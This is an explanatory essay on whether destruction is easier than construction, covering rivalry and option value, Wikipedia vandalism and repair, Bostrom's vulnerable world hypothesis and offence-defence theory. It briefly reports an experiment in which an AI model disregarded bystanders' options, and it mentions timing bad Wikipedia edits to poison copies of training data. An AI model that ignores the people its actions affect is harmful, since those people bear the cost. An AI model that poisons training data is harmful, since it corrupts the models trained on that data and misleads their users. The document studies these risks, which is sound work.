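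Equal weights were an arbitrary choice, and the method requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd. The bystanders in these experiments also never learned to avoid the assistant or to retaliate. Still, the trial shows fairly clearly that the assistant's concern for one agent's options did not extend to anyone else's until the designers added the other agent to its objective.

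### How rivalry erodes the value of waiting

The landowner who waited for a survey before clearing her forest could be sure it would still be hers next year. Firms that might invest in the same market often can't be sure the opportunity will still be there if they wait. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes how a firm can profit at its rival's expense by adopting a new technology first, but may pay less for it by waiting.

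Suppose two mining firms could open the same deposit at a cost of 10. By next year they will know whether it is worth 24 or 4, which are equally likely. A sole owner who opened the mine now would gain 4 on average, since the deposit's average value is 14. If we ignore interest and a year's lost output, the owner would do better to wait. It would then open the mine only if the deposit turned out to be worth 24, and would gain 14 half the time, or 7 on average.

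With two firms, whoever moves first gets the deposit. If they move at the same time, they toss a coin for it and the loser pays nothing. One firm's average gain is then:

| | Rival waits | Rival opens now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3.5 | 0 |
| Open now | 4 | 2 |

Opening now is better for each firm whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each can then expect 2, instead of the 3.5 it would have had if both had waited. Rivalry removes the entire value of waiting, even though neither firm is short-sighted or mistaken about the numbers.

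Rivalry doesn't always have this effect. If the deposit is worth either 28 or nothing, its average value is still 14, but the information is more valuable. Waiting would now be worth 9 to a sole owner and 4.5 to each of two rivals, which is more than the 4 either could get by acting now. Each firm is then willing to wait if it expects the other to wait, but will still rush if it expects the other to rush. With three firms, each one's share of the value of waiting falls to 3, so each would again rather act now. In general, n firms can wait together only if a sole owner would gain at least n times as much from waiting as from acting now.

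Formal models give similar results. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that two firms can both wait and adopt together late if the gain from going first is small enough. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two firms in a growing market adopt together at the socially best date if demand is volatile enough. When the gain from going first is large, the threat of preemption makes the first firm adopt earlier, to the point where going first is worth no more than going second.

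Steg (2015), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, gives a numerical example of Fudenberg and Tirole's model. The technology costs 1 at the start and gets about 8% cheaper each year, and the interest rate is 2%. A firm earns 0.03 a year while it is the only adopter and 0.012 a year once both have adopted. A firm that was certain of going first would wait about 15 years. When a rival could adopt before it, the first adoption comes after about 7 years, and the early adopter's discounted profit is about a fifth lower than if it could have waited. The second firm adopts after about 26 years in either case and gains nothing from the first firm's earlier adoption.

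With more firms, the value of waiting can almost disappear. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that competition "drastically erodes" this value, and that firms invest when a project is barely worth its cost. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, gives formulas for a market in which firms add capacity bit by bit. If P is the price at which new capacity just pays for itself, and g is the percentage by which the price falls when supply rises by 1%, a monopolist waits until the price reaches P/(1 − g), and two equal firms wait until it reaches P/(1 − g/2). When g is 0.5, the monopolist waits for 2P, the two firms for about 1.33P, and ten equal firms, by the same rule, for about 1.05P. New capacity lowers the price for everyone, but each firm counts only the loss on its own sales, so firms with smaller shares have less reason to wait.

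In Grenadier's model, firms commit to their plans at the start and never respond to each other. Novy-Marx reports that Back and Paulsen object that real firms would depart from such plans to preempt their rivals. When firms can respond to each other, a range of outcomes can be sustained. In *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024), a firm that invests more than planned causes its rival to invest more too, so it gains nothing by preempting, and both can keep some of the value of waiting. Novy-Marx finds that two firms could behave like a monopolist and share the profits, but only if each could see and respond to the other's every move immediately.

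More rivals don't always make firms invest sooner. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe a model with room for three firms in the market, in which the first firm invests later than it would with one rival but earlier than a monopolist would. They also cover cases in which a firm can learn from another's investment. If that benefit is large enough, it is better to move second, and each firm may wait for the other to go first. Agents may therefore use up the options they compete for too early and be too slow to develop shared ones.

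Option value gives an agent a reason to hold back only if the agent expects the option to survive until it has learned what it wants to know. If a forest owner thinks a neighbour will fell her trees next winter, she has good reason to fell them herself this autumn, however much she cares about the distant future.

### Total losses and individual incentives

The premise that destruction harms more agents than it benefits also has to be tested in cases where agents want conflicting options. Suppose one family holds a plot that ten others want. Salting the soil would harm all eleven families, which fits Ryo's claim that destroying options goes against more agents. But driving the family out would harm only that family and give the other ten a chance at the land. The claim gives the family no protection, and counting the families on each side may support evicting it.

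The total losses from destruction may far exceed the gains without influencing anyone's decision. Suppose a landowner has no other use for her forest and gains 6 by clearing it, while the floods that follow make each of a hundred households downstream lose 1, or 100 in all. If she cares nothing for the village, she will clear the forest however many households it has.

The size of the total loss begins to matter once she bears some of it. If she bears a share s of the village's loss, because she owns property there, expects a court to fine her or cares about the villagers, she will spare the forest when 100s is greater than 6. A share of just over 6% is enough, or just over 0.6% with a thousand households. The argument for cooperation is strongest here, because she needs very little concern for the village when the losses are very lopsided. The joint objective in Yang and colleagues' trial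 and the overlapping rewards on Harris's grid both gave the stronger agent a stake in the weaker one's results, but in both cases the experimenters supplied that stake.

The losers can also organise. If every household pays 0.07, the village can offer the landowner 7 to leave the trees standing, which is more than the 6 she would get by clearing them. But each household would rather the others paid, and if fifteen refuse, the fund falls to 5.95 and she clears the trees. If holding meetings and collecting the money costs more than 0.94 per household, the village does better to put up with the floods.

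A successful deal also gives every other owner upstream a reason to prepare to clear their forest and wait for an offer. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) include extortion among the forms that conflict between AI agents can take, and list the difficulty of making credible commitments among the causes of conflict. They also point out that agents faithful to their own principals can still come into conflict when the principals' interests diverge. For example, a perfectly loyal steward would clear the forest if the landowner would have cleared it herself.

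Without a court, the landowner could take the 7 and clear the forest anyway. The village could instead pay her every year for as long as the trees stand. At an interest rate of 5%, anything above 0.3 a year is worth more to her than the 6 she would get from clearing now. Her long horizon now gives her a reason to keep the forest, provided that she trusts the village to keep paying and expects nobody else to clear it first.

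## Is destruction easier than construction?

Destroying a thing is easier than preserving it because preserving it requires keeping all of it working, and destroying it only requires making it stop. Gould called this difference the great asymmetry in his essay. It has several sources, which don't apply equally to everything.

### Why things break more easily than they form

Only a few of the ways to arrange a thing's parts produce something that works. Suppose a machine has ten different parts and runs in only one of their 3,628,800 possible orders. Someone who knows nothing about the machine can stop it by swapping any two parts, but would need about 3.6 million attempts on average to build it by shuffling the parts at random.

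Builders rarely try arrangements at random. A mechanic with the plans can put the machine together in ten steps, so building it takes her only ten times as many steps as breaking it. The count of arrangements explains why blind interference almost always does harm, and why a builder needs knowledge that a destroyer doesn't. It doesn't measure the labour of building, and it doesn't apply to things such as a woodpile, where order doesn't matter.

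Many structures also need all their parts. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, however high the others are. Similarly, if a machine has 100 essential parts that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the machine works about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 such parts, it would work about 37% of the time. An attacker can cause failure more reliably than chance does by choosing which part to break, and a defender who can't predict the choice has to guard all of them.

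The island example is also somewhat encouraging for cooperation. An owner who lets his wall crumble floods his own land, and his neighbours' walls cannot make up for it, so he is less tempted to leave the work to others than people usually are with a shared good. But this helps only if everyone on the coast wants to stay dry, because a single owner who wants the island flooded can flood it alone.

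Building also takes time, during which the work is exposed to attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that raiders come and wreck whatever is unfinished. A project that needs n years in a row without a raid will take (0.9⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.1 years on average. A one-year house takes 1.1 years, a ten-year hall takes about 19, and a thirty-year cathedral takes about 226. The threat barely delays the house but makes the cathedral almost hopeless, and builders may give up such long projects before any raider appears.

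### What attacks cost and what they destroy

Few records give both the cost of an attack and the cost of the damage. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, found that the plotters spent $400,000 to $500,000. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2002 that the attack would cost New York City $33 billion to $36 billion by June 2002, or roughly $66,000 to $90,000 for each dollar the plotters spent. The Commission's figure excludes the Afghan camps where the hijackers trained and the hijackers' lives. The bank's figure covers only one city for nine months, excludes the Pentagon and the wars that followed, and counts the deaths only as lost wages.

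The British government's official account of the London bombings of 7 July 2005 put the cost of the attack at less than £8,000. The four bombers killed 52 other people. The cost estimate excludes the bombers' labour and their lives, and the loss they caused can't be measured in money in the same way.

Destruction can be much easier than construction even without explosives. In September 2023 two men with a chainsaw took a few minutes to fell the Sycamore Gap tree, a landmark beside Hadrian's Wall in northern England. Prosecutors valued the damage to the tree at about £620,000. That figure is a valuer's estimate, because nobody can buy a replacement that has stood in that spot for more than a century. The stump has put out new shoots, which may replace the tree in another century or so.

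All three attacks succeeded, so their costs make attacking look cheaper than it is, because they leave out the money spent on failed plots. If only one in ten plots on the scale of September 2001 succeeded, each success would cost about 5 million dollars, and the loss would still be thousands of times greater than that.

The attackers also relied on things that other people had built, such as the airliners hijacked in 2001. When nothing suitable is available, people who want to cause destruction have to build the means themselves, which can be very hard. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or other non-state organisation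 has ever had one.

### Damage that takes seconds to undo

Anyone can delete in seconds a Wikipedia article that took days to write, but the site saves every earlier version, and any reader can restore one. An early Wikipedia page, preserved in the historical reconstruction *Wikipedia 10K Redux*, argued that vandals would have little incentive to ruin a page because they would know that others could quickly restore it.

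In *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (2004), Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave measured how long damage to Wikipedia pages lasted. They searched the site's archive up to May 2003 for mass deletions, which they defined as edits that left a page at least 90% smaller than its previous maximum size. They excluded redirects and edits by administrators.

| Kind of edit | Number | Median time until the next change | Mean time |
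|---|---|---|---|
| All edits to articles | 618,502 | 90.4 minutes | 22.3 days |
| Mass deletions | 3,574 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 days |
| Mass deletions that left an obscenity | 47 | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 days |

The medians give the typical repair time. The means are thousands of times longer because a few deletions went unnoticed for weeks or months. Many of the 3,574 deletions were well-intentioned. Viégas and colleagues suggest that editors respond so fast because watchlists notify them when someone changes a page they care about.

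Repair time matters less than how many people see the damage. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) used traffic records to estimate how many readers opened each damaged version of an article between September 2002 and October 2006. They counted a version as damaged if an editor later restored an earlier text exactly and left a comment suggesting the repair of vandalism, or if an anti-vandalism tool or bot did so.

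About 5% of all versions were damaged, but they received only 188 million of some 51 billion views, or 0.37%. Editors repaired 42% of incidents before the page's next expected view, but 11% lasted beyond 100 views and 0.06% beyond 10,000. The share of views that showed a damaged version was rising, and reached 0.67% in October 2006. Part of the rise came from editors labelling their repairs more clearly. After correcting for this, Priedhorsky and colleagues found that damage had about 14 times as much impact in 2006 as in 2003.

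These shares are probably somewhat low. Three people checked a sample by hand and found that 77% of the versions the method had flagged were damaged, but that it had flagged only 62% of the damaged versions. If the same rates held for views, the true share over the whole period would be nearer 0.46%. That figure still omits damage that nobody reversed.

The early page's account of restoration was correct, but it overstated the effect on incentives. Priedhorsky and colleagues counted about 2.1 million incidents in four years. Restoration leaves little reason to try to spoil a page permanently, but anyone who enjoys a few minutes of mischief can still have that every time.

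The worst failures occurred in articles that few editors were watching. In early 2006 someone deleted all the text of the article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. The article was the top Google result for the word, but people edited it only about once every 19 days, so perhaps none of its thousands of readers knew how to repair it. In the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin, a vandal replaced the introduction. Someone removed the vandal's text the next day but forgot to restore the introduction, which stayed missing for three months. Fast repair isn't always enough. Vandals hit the article "Wiki" so often in October 2006 that more than a tenth of its views showed damage, although editors undid most of the vandalism within minutes or hours.

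Editors also have to recognise damage before they can undo it. A blank page is obvious, but a wrong date is easy to miss, so a vandal can make repair harder by keeping the damage small. Priedhorsky and colleagues classed 20% of a sample of 308 incidents as misinformation, and their three judges agreed much less often about these than about mass deletions.

To find damaging edits, reviewers have to check the good ones too. Priedhorsky and colleagues assumed 280,000 edits a day and half a minute to check each one, or about 2,300 hours of reading a day. Since about one edit in twenty was damaging, reviewers would spend roughly ten minutes for each damaging edit they found, probably far longer than the vandal took to make it.

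Software now does much of the work of repairing vandalism on Wikipedia. The number of times readers viewed a damaged page dropped sharply after bots that reverse vandalism came into wide use in 2006, although Priedhorsky and colleagues thought it too early to judge the lasting effect. Better evidence comes from the first half of 2011, when ClueBot NG, one of the busiest of these bots, stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a stretch. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found that edits took almost twice as long to reverse while the bot was down. Other editors and tools did eventually remove the damage, so the bot's main effect was to speed up repairs.

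A more recent study, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), found that roughly 35% of reversals on the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 took more than 30 minutes. This doesn't show that repair has slowed since 2003, because the count includes many kinds of reversal and the early medians covered only mass deletions. But half an hour can still matter when people copy the whole site at a known time, which was the study's concern, because a bad edit that is live at that moment stays in the copy after editors remove it from the page.

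Easy repair can also discourage the people who build. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) presents evidence that Wikipedia's stricter quality control, including its automatic tools for rejecting edits, helped to drive newcomers away. A newcomer whose first honest edit is removed within a minute may not make another, and the articles she would have written can't be restored from an archive.

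### The cost of attack against the cost of restoration

The important comparison is therefore between the cost of an attack and the cost of restoration, which may be far lower than the original cost of building. Let a be the attacker's cost, r the cost of restoration, and d the harm people suffer until the repair is complete. For each unit the attacker spends, everyone else loses (r + d)/a.

In the earlier example, a bridge took 10,000 days of labour to build and ten to destroy. If the town had to rebuild it completely, the ratio would be 1,000, even without counting the lost crossings. If the piers survived and the town could lay a new deck in 200 days, the ratio would be 20. For an article that took forty hours to write and a minute to delete, the ratio would be 2,400 without an archive. If there is an archive, and a reviewer spends ten minutes finding the damage and half a minute undoing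 it, the ratio is about 10, not counting any harm to readers in the meantime.

In some settings, destruction and construction take equal effort. In 2017 Reddit opened Place, a shared canvas on which each user could colour one small tile and then had to wait several minutes before colouring another. Spoiling or repairing a tile took one turn, so a picture's survival depended mainly on whether more people turned up to defend it than to attack it. Ryo's argument that more agents want to preserve things than destroy them is strongest under these conditions. If each attacker can undo the work of a thousand builders, builders who outnumber attackers by a hundred to one are still too few.

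Restoration can also be impossible. Nobody can bring back a dead person, and extinction eliminates a species and everything that might have descended from it. Courts and governments put prices on lives to make decisions, but paying the price doesn't restore the life.

Over long periods this difference becomes very large. Suppose that something replaceable, like a bridge or an article, and something irreplaceable, like a species, each face a 1% chance of destruction every year. If people take a year to rebuild the replaceable one each time it is destroyed, it will exist about 99% of the time. The irreplaceable one has only a 37% chance of surviving a century, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years.

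### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom asks what would happen if one person could do irreparable damage on a very large scale. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

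Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and some metal. Banning physics would only delay the discovery, and governments could not collect every pane of glass. He expects that many cities would fall to nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, no world authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.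 Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Some of his scenarios don't depend on destruction becoming easier. Powerful states might gain so much from striking first that ordinary motives would lead them to do it, or millions of people might each profit from doing a little damage that adds up to disaster. A technology that everyone involved had judged safe might also destroy civilisation by accident. The "easy nukes" example bears most directly on the asymmetry.

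The danger depends on how much harm a weapon can do as well as how easy it is to make. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If it is a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, but if it is a germ that can kill billions after a single release, one such team is enough to cause a catastrophe. A world is vulnerable in this way if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm.

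### The arithmetic of many hands

Suppose that N people could each use a devastating weapon, and that each has an independent probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With a million people and a yearly probability of one in a million each, the chance of at least one use in a year is about 63%. The average is one use a year, but some years would have several and about 37% would have none. With 100,000 people the chance falls to about 10%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. To keep the risk from a million people down to 1% a year, each person's probability would have to be about one in 100 million.

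This arithmetic seriously weakens the argument from majorities. Even if 999,999 people in a million in that population want the world to survive, and care about their options as much as Ryo would like, that doesn't make the world safe. The outcome depends on the least restrained person who has the weapon, much as the safety of Hirshleifer's island depends on its lowest wall.

How the 63% risk changes over time depends on whether the same people are dangerous every year. Bostrom says it is plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment, but he doesn't give a yearly probability. If these are fixed individuals, a random group of a million people has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a group that contains none this year will contain none next year unless its members change. If instead everyone has a separate one-in-a-million chance of becoming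 dangerous each year, the group faces the 63% risk every year, and its chance of getting through ten years is about one in 22,000.

The simple formula also assumes that people act independently. If they tend to act together, because they share a cause or copy one another, the same average number of attacks falls in fewer, worse years. Bostrom expects some copying, since the first attack would give others the idea. A quiet decade might then be more likely than the simple formula implies, so it would be weaker evidence that the risk is low.

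Better education or mental health care might shrink the residual. In the example, halving each person's probability would lower the yearly risk from 63% to 39%. Bostrom expects a much smaller reduction in the overall risk, perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers a future technology would require. Halving the number of destroyers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty is spread evenly over four powers of ten, halving the residual helps in about 7.5% of cases.

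### Objections to the hypothesis

The most basic objection is that nobody has shown that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom agrees that the question is open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He attributes humanity's survival of its inventions so far to luck, but we would also expect humanity to have survived if very destructive technologies tend to be hard to make. The history of nuclear weapons fits both explanations.

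The absence of visible alien civilisations doesn't settle whether destruction is easier than construction. Some people have taken it as a sign that such civilisations destroy themselves. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the hypothesis with a 1978 passage in which Carl Sagan calls this despair premature. The passage mentions another possible explanation, that humans are among the first to develop advanced technology.

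The p in the many-hands calculation should also be the probability that someone who has the weapon would use it, which may be far lower than the probability for the general population. If using the weapon takes years of training and steady work with colleagues, many of the people who would want to use it will never be able to. Bostrom accepts that the risk depends on how many people are both willing and able, and suggests that screening the staff of certain laboratories could help while a technology remains difficult. But he replies that technologies tend to get easier to use. In the glass-and-battery world, nearly everyone who is willing is also able.

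Inventing an affordable protection can also close a vulnerability. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. This is his most attractive remedy for someone who wants to keep options open, because it postpones a few options without giving anybody control over the rest. It fails if destruction keeps its advantage even when both kinds of technology are fully developed, and Bostrom offers no way to tell in advance whether that will happen.

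### Objections to the remedies

Bostrom argues that a general solution would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

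The system would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million is a plotter, a world of eight billion people has 8,000 of them. Police who stopped 99.9% would still miss eight on average. If they stopped 99.99%, the chance that at least one got through would be about 55%. That risk might be tolerable if each plotter could destroy one city, but not if each could kill billions.

False alarms are another difficulty. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, even that ratio would require a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000. A system that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would imprison eight million innocent people worldwide.

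Bostrom himself lists many of the political dangers. Universal surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no rival state would be left to show a better way. Building the system and leaving it switched off would not remove the danger, since someone could later switch it on. Bostrom says he has not weighed these dangers against the benefits, and that his argument gives one reason for such powers without establishing that they are justified overall.

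This tradeoff is especially awkward for an agent that values options, because the panopticon would protect everyone's future from a few destroyers by giving a small number of people the means to close off almost any choice they disliked. Those people would come from the same varied population as everyone else, so the more of them there were, the likelier it would be that one would misuse that power. Fewer people would be able to do irreparable harm, but each could do far more of it. Bostrom also notes that strong control at home has often made wars between states bloodier, because it lets governments tax, conscript and persuade their people more effectively.

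## Does easy destruction give the attacker the advantage?

Easy destruction helps a ferryman who only wants a town's bridge gone, but it may do little for a neighbouring lord who wants to capture the bridge and collect its tolls. Political scientists have mostly studied attackers who, like the lord, want to take something, so they usually measure the attacker's advantage by the cost of conquest.

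### The balance as a ratio of costs

In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Suppose the town spends 100 on guarding its bridge. If the lord must spend 300 to capture it, the ratio is 3:1, which favours defence. If he needs to spend only 50, the ratio is 1:2, which favours attack.

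How much an attacker must spend relative to the defender depends on what the attacker wants. In an essay from the blog The Course Correct, a hypothetical country must outspend its mountainous neighbour three to one to seize half the neighbour's land. The country might only need to match its neighbour's spending to seize all of it, because the neighbour has too few people to defend every valley.

Any two rivals also have two ratios, since either could attack. In the essay's main example, Countryland must spend 3 to overcome each 1 that Nationplace spends on defence, and 6 to stop each 1 that Nationplace spends on attack. Nationplace has the advantage either way, but its advantage is larger when it attacks than when Countryland does. Multiplying the two ratios gives a compound balance of 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, and any figure below 1 means that both countries do relatively better by attacking. Nationplace's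 strong defences therefore don't guarantee peace, because Countryland may attack first for fear of being attacked.

### Weapons that wreck the prize

*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) includes a model of an attack that damages the territory being fought over. Two sides invest in military strength, and the stronger side wins the territory. The damage is proportional to the attacker's strength, and an attacker who wins is left with the damaged territory.

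For example, suppose the town is worth 100 to the lord. With his old siege engines, he would spend 40 on winning and destroy 30 of the town's value, leaving a gain of 30. With new cannon, he would spend only 20 but destroy 90, leaving a loss of 10. The cannon make destruction much easier, but they leave him no reason to conquer the town. He might still use them for blackmail, since the town would pay a good deal to avoid losing 90. But the townspeople may doubt the threat, because carrying it out would gain him nothing.

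Nuclear weapons destroy cities more easily than anything else, yet Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that they gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. To conquer a nuclear power, an attacker would first have to destroy so many of its weapons that it could not do unacceptable damage in return. Because the weapons are small, light and cheap for their power, a defender can keep enough of them out of the attacker's reach to retaliate.

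This advantage protects a country's independence without shielding any of its cities. It also depends on the attacker wanting to survive, and the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" may not want to.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's four worlds

Two towns that want only to be left alone may still frighten each other. If one hires soldiers in case of attack, the other sees that those soldiers could march on it and hires some too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis asked when the problem is severe and when it nearly disappears.

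His answer depends partly on how much it costs to respond. Suppose a town needs to spend only half as much on defence as its neighbour spends on forces that could attack. If the neighbour adds 10, the town adds 5, the neighbour answers with 2.5, and the additions keep shrinking towards a total of 20. If each side must instead spend one and a half times what the other added, the additions grow from 10 to 15 to 22.5 and so on until one side runs out of money.

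Jervis treated first-strike advantage as a separate matter. Two sides that have stopped adding forces may still be in danger if each believes that whoever strikes first will win.

The rest of his answer is whether outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Crossing this with the question of which side has the advantage gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
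|---|---|---|
| Arms look alike | The most dangerous world. Precautions look like preparations for attack, and waiting is risky. | Precautions still cause alarm, but each side can offset the other's fairly cheaply. |
| Arms can be told apart | Peaceful states can show their intentions by buying defensive arms, but these are poor value and an aggressor may still win. | The safest world. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. |

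Jervis thought most of history came closest to a world in which defence is stronger than attack but offensive and defensive arms look alike, because states with fortresses usually also had armies that could attack.

Ryo's proposed alliance relies on an industry focused on defence, so it would work best in the safest of these worlds. Its members would have to find arms that protect them well and that outsiders recognise as harmless. This is difficult because defences can also make it safer to attack. In another of The Course Correct's examples, a third country has secretly stockpiled a contagious germ but doesn't release it for fear that it will spread back across the border. Once Countryland builds impenetrable walls, the third country can attack without infecting itself.

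### Does easy conquest cause war?

Van Evera argues that war is much more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders think it is. He notes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a period "offense dominant" when attack is easier than usual. Easy conquest tempts greedy states to attack because winning takes little effort, and frightened states because their borders are hard to defend. When conquest is easy, states also keep more secrets, bargain harder and break agreements sooner, since small gains can grow into large ones.

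He explains first-strike advantage by imagining a surprise attack that turns a 2-to-1 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage. The surprise gains the attacker little if it needs 3 to 1 to conquer, but decides the war if it needs only 1.5 to 1.

To test the theory, Van Evera judged how easy conquest was in Europe, and how easy leaders thought it was, taking account of both military and diplomatic conditions.

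| Period | Conditions favoured | Leaders thought they favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1815–56 | Defence | Defence | Low |
| 1856–71 | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defence | Defence | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defence | Attack | High |
| 1919–45 | Attack | Attack | High |
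| 1945–1990s | Defence | Defence | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war followed beliefs about the balance between offence and defence more closely than the balance itself. The overall pattern is clear, but this conclusion rests on one period, 1890–1918, the only one for which he scored beliefs and actual conditions differently. He also assigned the scores himself, knowing which periods had been violent.

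Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reports that several scholars think Van Evera's definition of the offense-defense balance is too broad. It covers technology, military doctrine, geography, domestic politics and alliances, so nobody can measure the total reliably. They add that the theory's main prediction risks becoming circular if the balance is just another name for how feasible conquest is.

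Keir Lieber prefers to count technology alone, which is easier to check. But according to Lynn-Jones, he is also among those who tested the theory against wars and battles and concluded that it failed. Lynn-Jones finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but agrees that scholars should stop looking for a single balance and treat the theory as a family of related theories.

Stephen Biddle stresses how armies use their weapons. A defender with several lines and a reserve can give ground and then counterattack, while one who puts everyone in the front trench may lose as soon as the enemy breaks through. For attackers, too, the effect of tanks depended on how they were organised as well as how many there were. Trager describes how Germany grouped its tanks in divisions that could race ahead and encircle an enemy, whereas tanks attached to infantry moved at walking pace.

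Van Evera reports a more basic doubt from James Fearon, who suggests that easy conquest might make states more careful to avoid war, because losing is more likely to mean losing everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but says that very few leaders in history have reasoned this way.

One of Van Evera's own points favours Ryo's argument. When attack is easy, peaceful states have more reason to help a victim, because they may be next. If defence seems strong, each state expects to survive alone, so an aggressor can conquer its neighbours one at a time. He thinks this happened in the late 1930s, when countries that overrated defence were slow to unite against Hitler. In general, though, he expects the other effects of easy conquest to outweigh the extra cooperation.

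### When a quick war costs less

Easier attack can make war more likely but less damaging. Trager, writing with R. Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe, argues that as attack gets easier, states first become worse off and then somewhat better off. States do best when defence is strong, because they can keep the peace with few arms. When attack is somewhat easier, they need large armies to deter each other, and any war is long. When attack is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short, and states spend less on arms because an extra soldier matters less than moving first.

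In the simplest version of the model, two equal states each have an income of 1 a year, spend a on arms, and share a disputed prize worth v a year. With a discount rate of γ, the value of each course to one of them is:

- Peace: (1 − a + v/2)/(1 − γ)
- War: 1 − a + pw/(1 − γ), where w = v − c + γ(1 + r)

Here p is the chance of winning, c is the cost of the war spread over later years, and r is the yearly value of ruling the loser's land. The winner no longer needs an army, and the loser gets nothing after the first year.

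War can be worth more than peace, as in this example with invented numbers. Let v be 0.4, r be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. If strong defences keep the peace with arms of only 0.05, peace is worth 11.5. If deterrence requires arms of 0.5, peace is worth 7. If attack is so strong that both states strike at once, with arms of 0.2, a war cost of 0.2 and even odds of winning, war is worth 8.55 on average. That is more than peace under deterrence but less than peace under strong defences.

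But that average combines 16.3 for the winner with 0.8 for the loser. For an agent that cares about its long-run options, losing ends those options. The gain also comes from reducing two states to one, which is the domination Ryo's alliance is supposed to prevent.

Both sides cite ancient China. Van Evera reports that the number of independent states fell from two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth century and one in the late third, and that warfare grew more savage as attack grew stronger. Trager and his co-authors point out that the final conquest took only nine years and ended the wars between those states. Both accounts can be correct, since easy conquest may make the fighting worse until one state wins.

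The three writers caution that their model has only two states, so no third state can come to a victim's aid. They also say that a voluntary federation would bring the benefits of unity without the war. Leaders also often expect a quick victory but get a long struggle, as Japan did in Korea in 1592 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

### What happens as both sides spend more

The balance can also change when both sides invest more in what they already do. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing investment may favour attack at first and defence later. One of their examples is the search for software flaws.

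Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker needs just one that the defender hasn't found and fixed. If the attacker finds each flaw with probability p and the defender finds it with probability q, the attacker's chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − p(1 − q))¹⁰.

If both sides always search equally well, p and q rise together:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
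|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides search very little for flaws, the attacker rarely finds any. With moderate effort, each side finds flaws that the other misses, so the attacker has some to exploit. With great effort, the defender finds nearly all of them first.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other main example, an invasion by land, works in a similar way. An attacker can go round the defenders when armies are small, but not when they are large enough to cover the whole border. Van Evera notes that this happened on the western front in the First World War.

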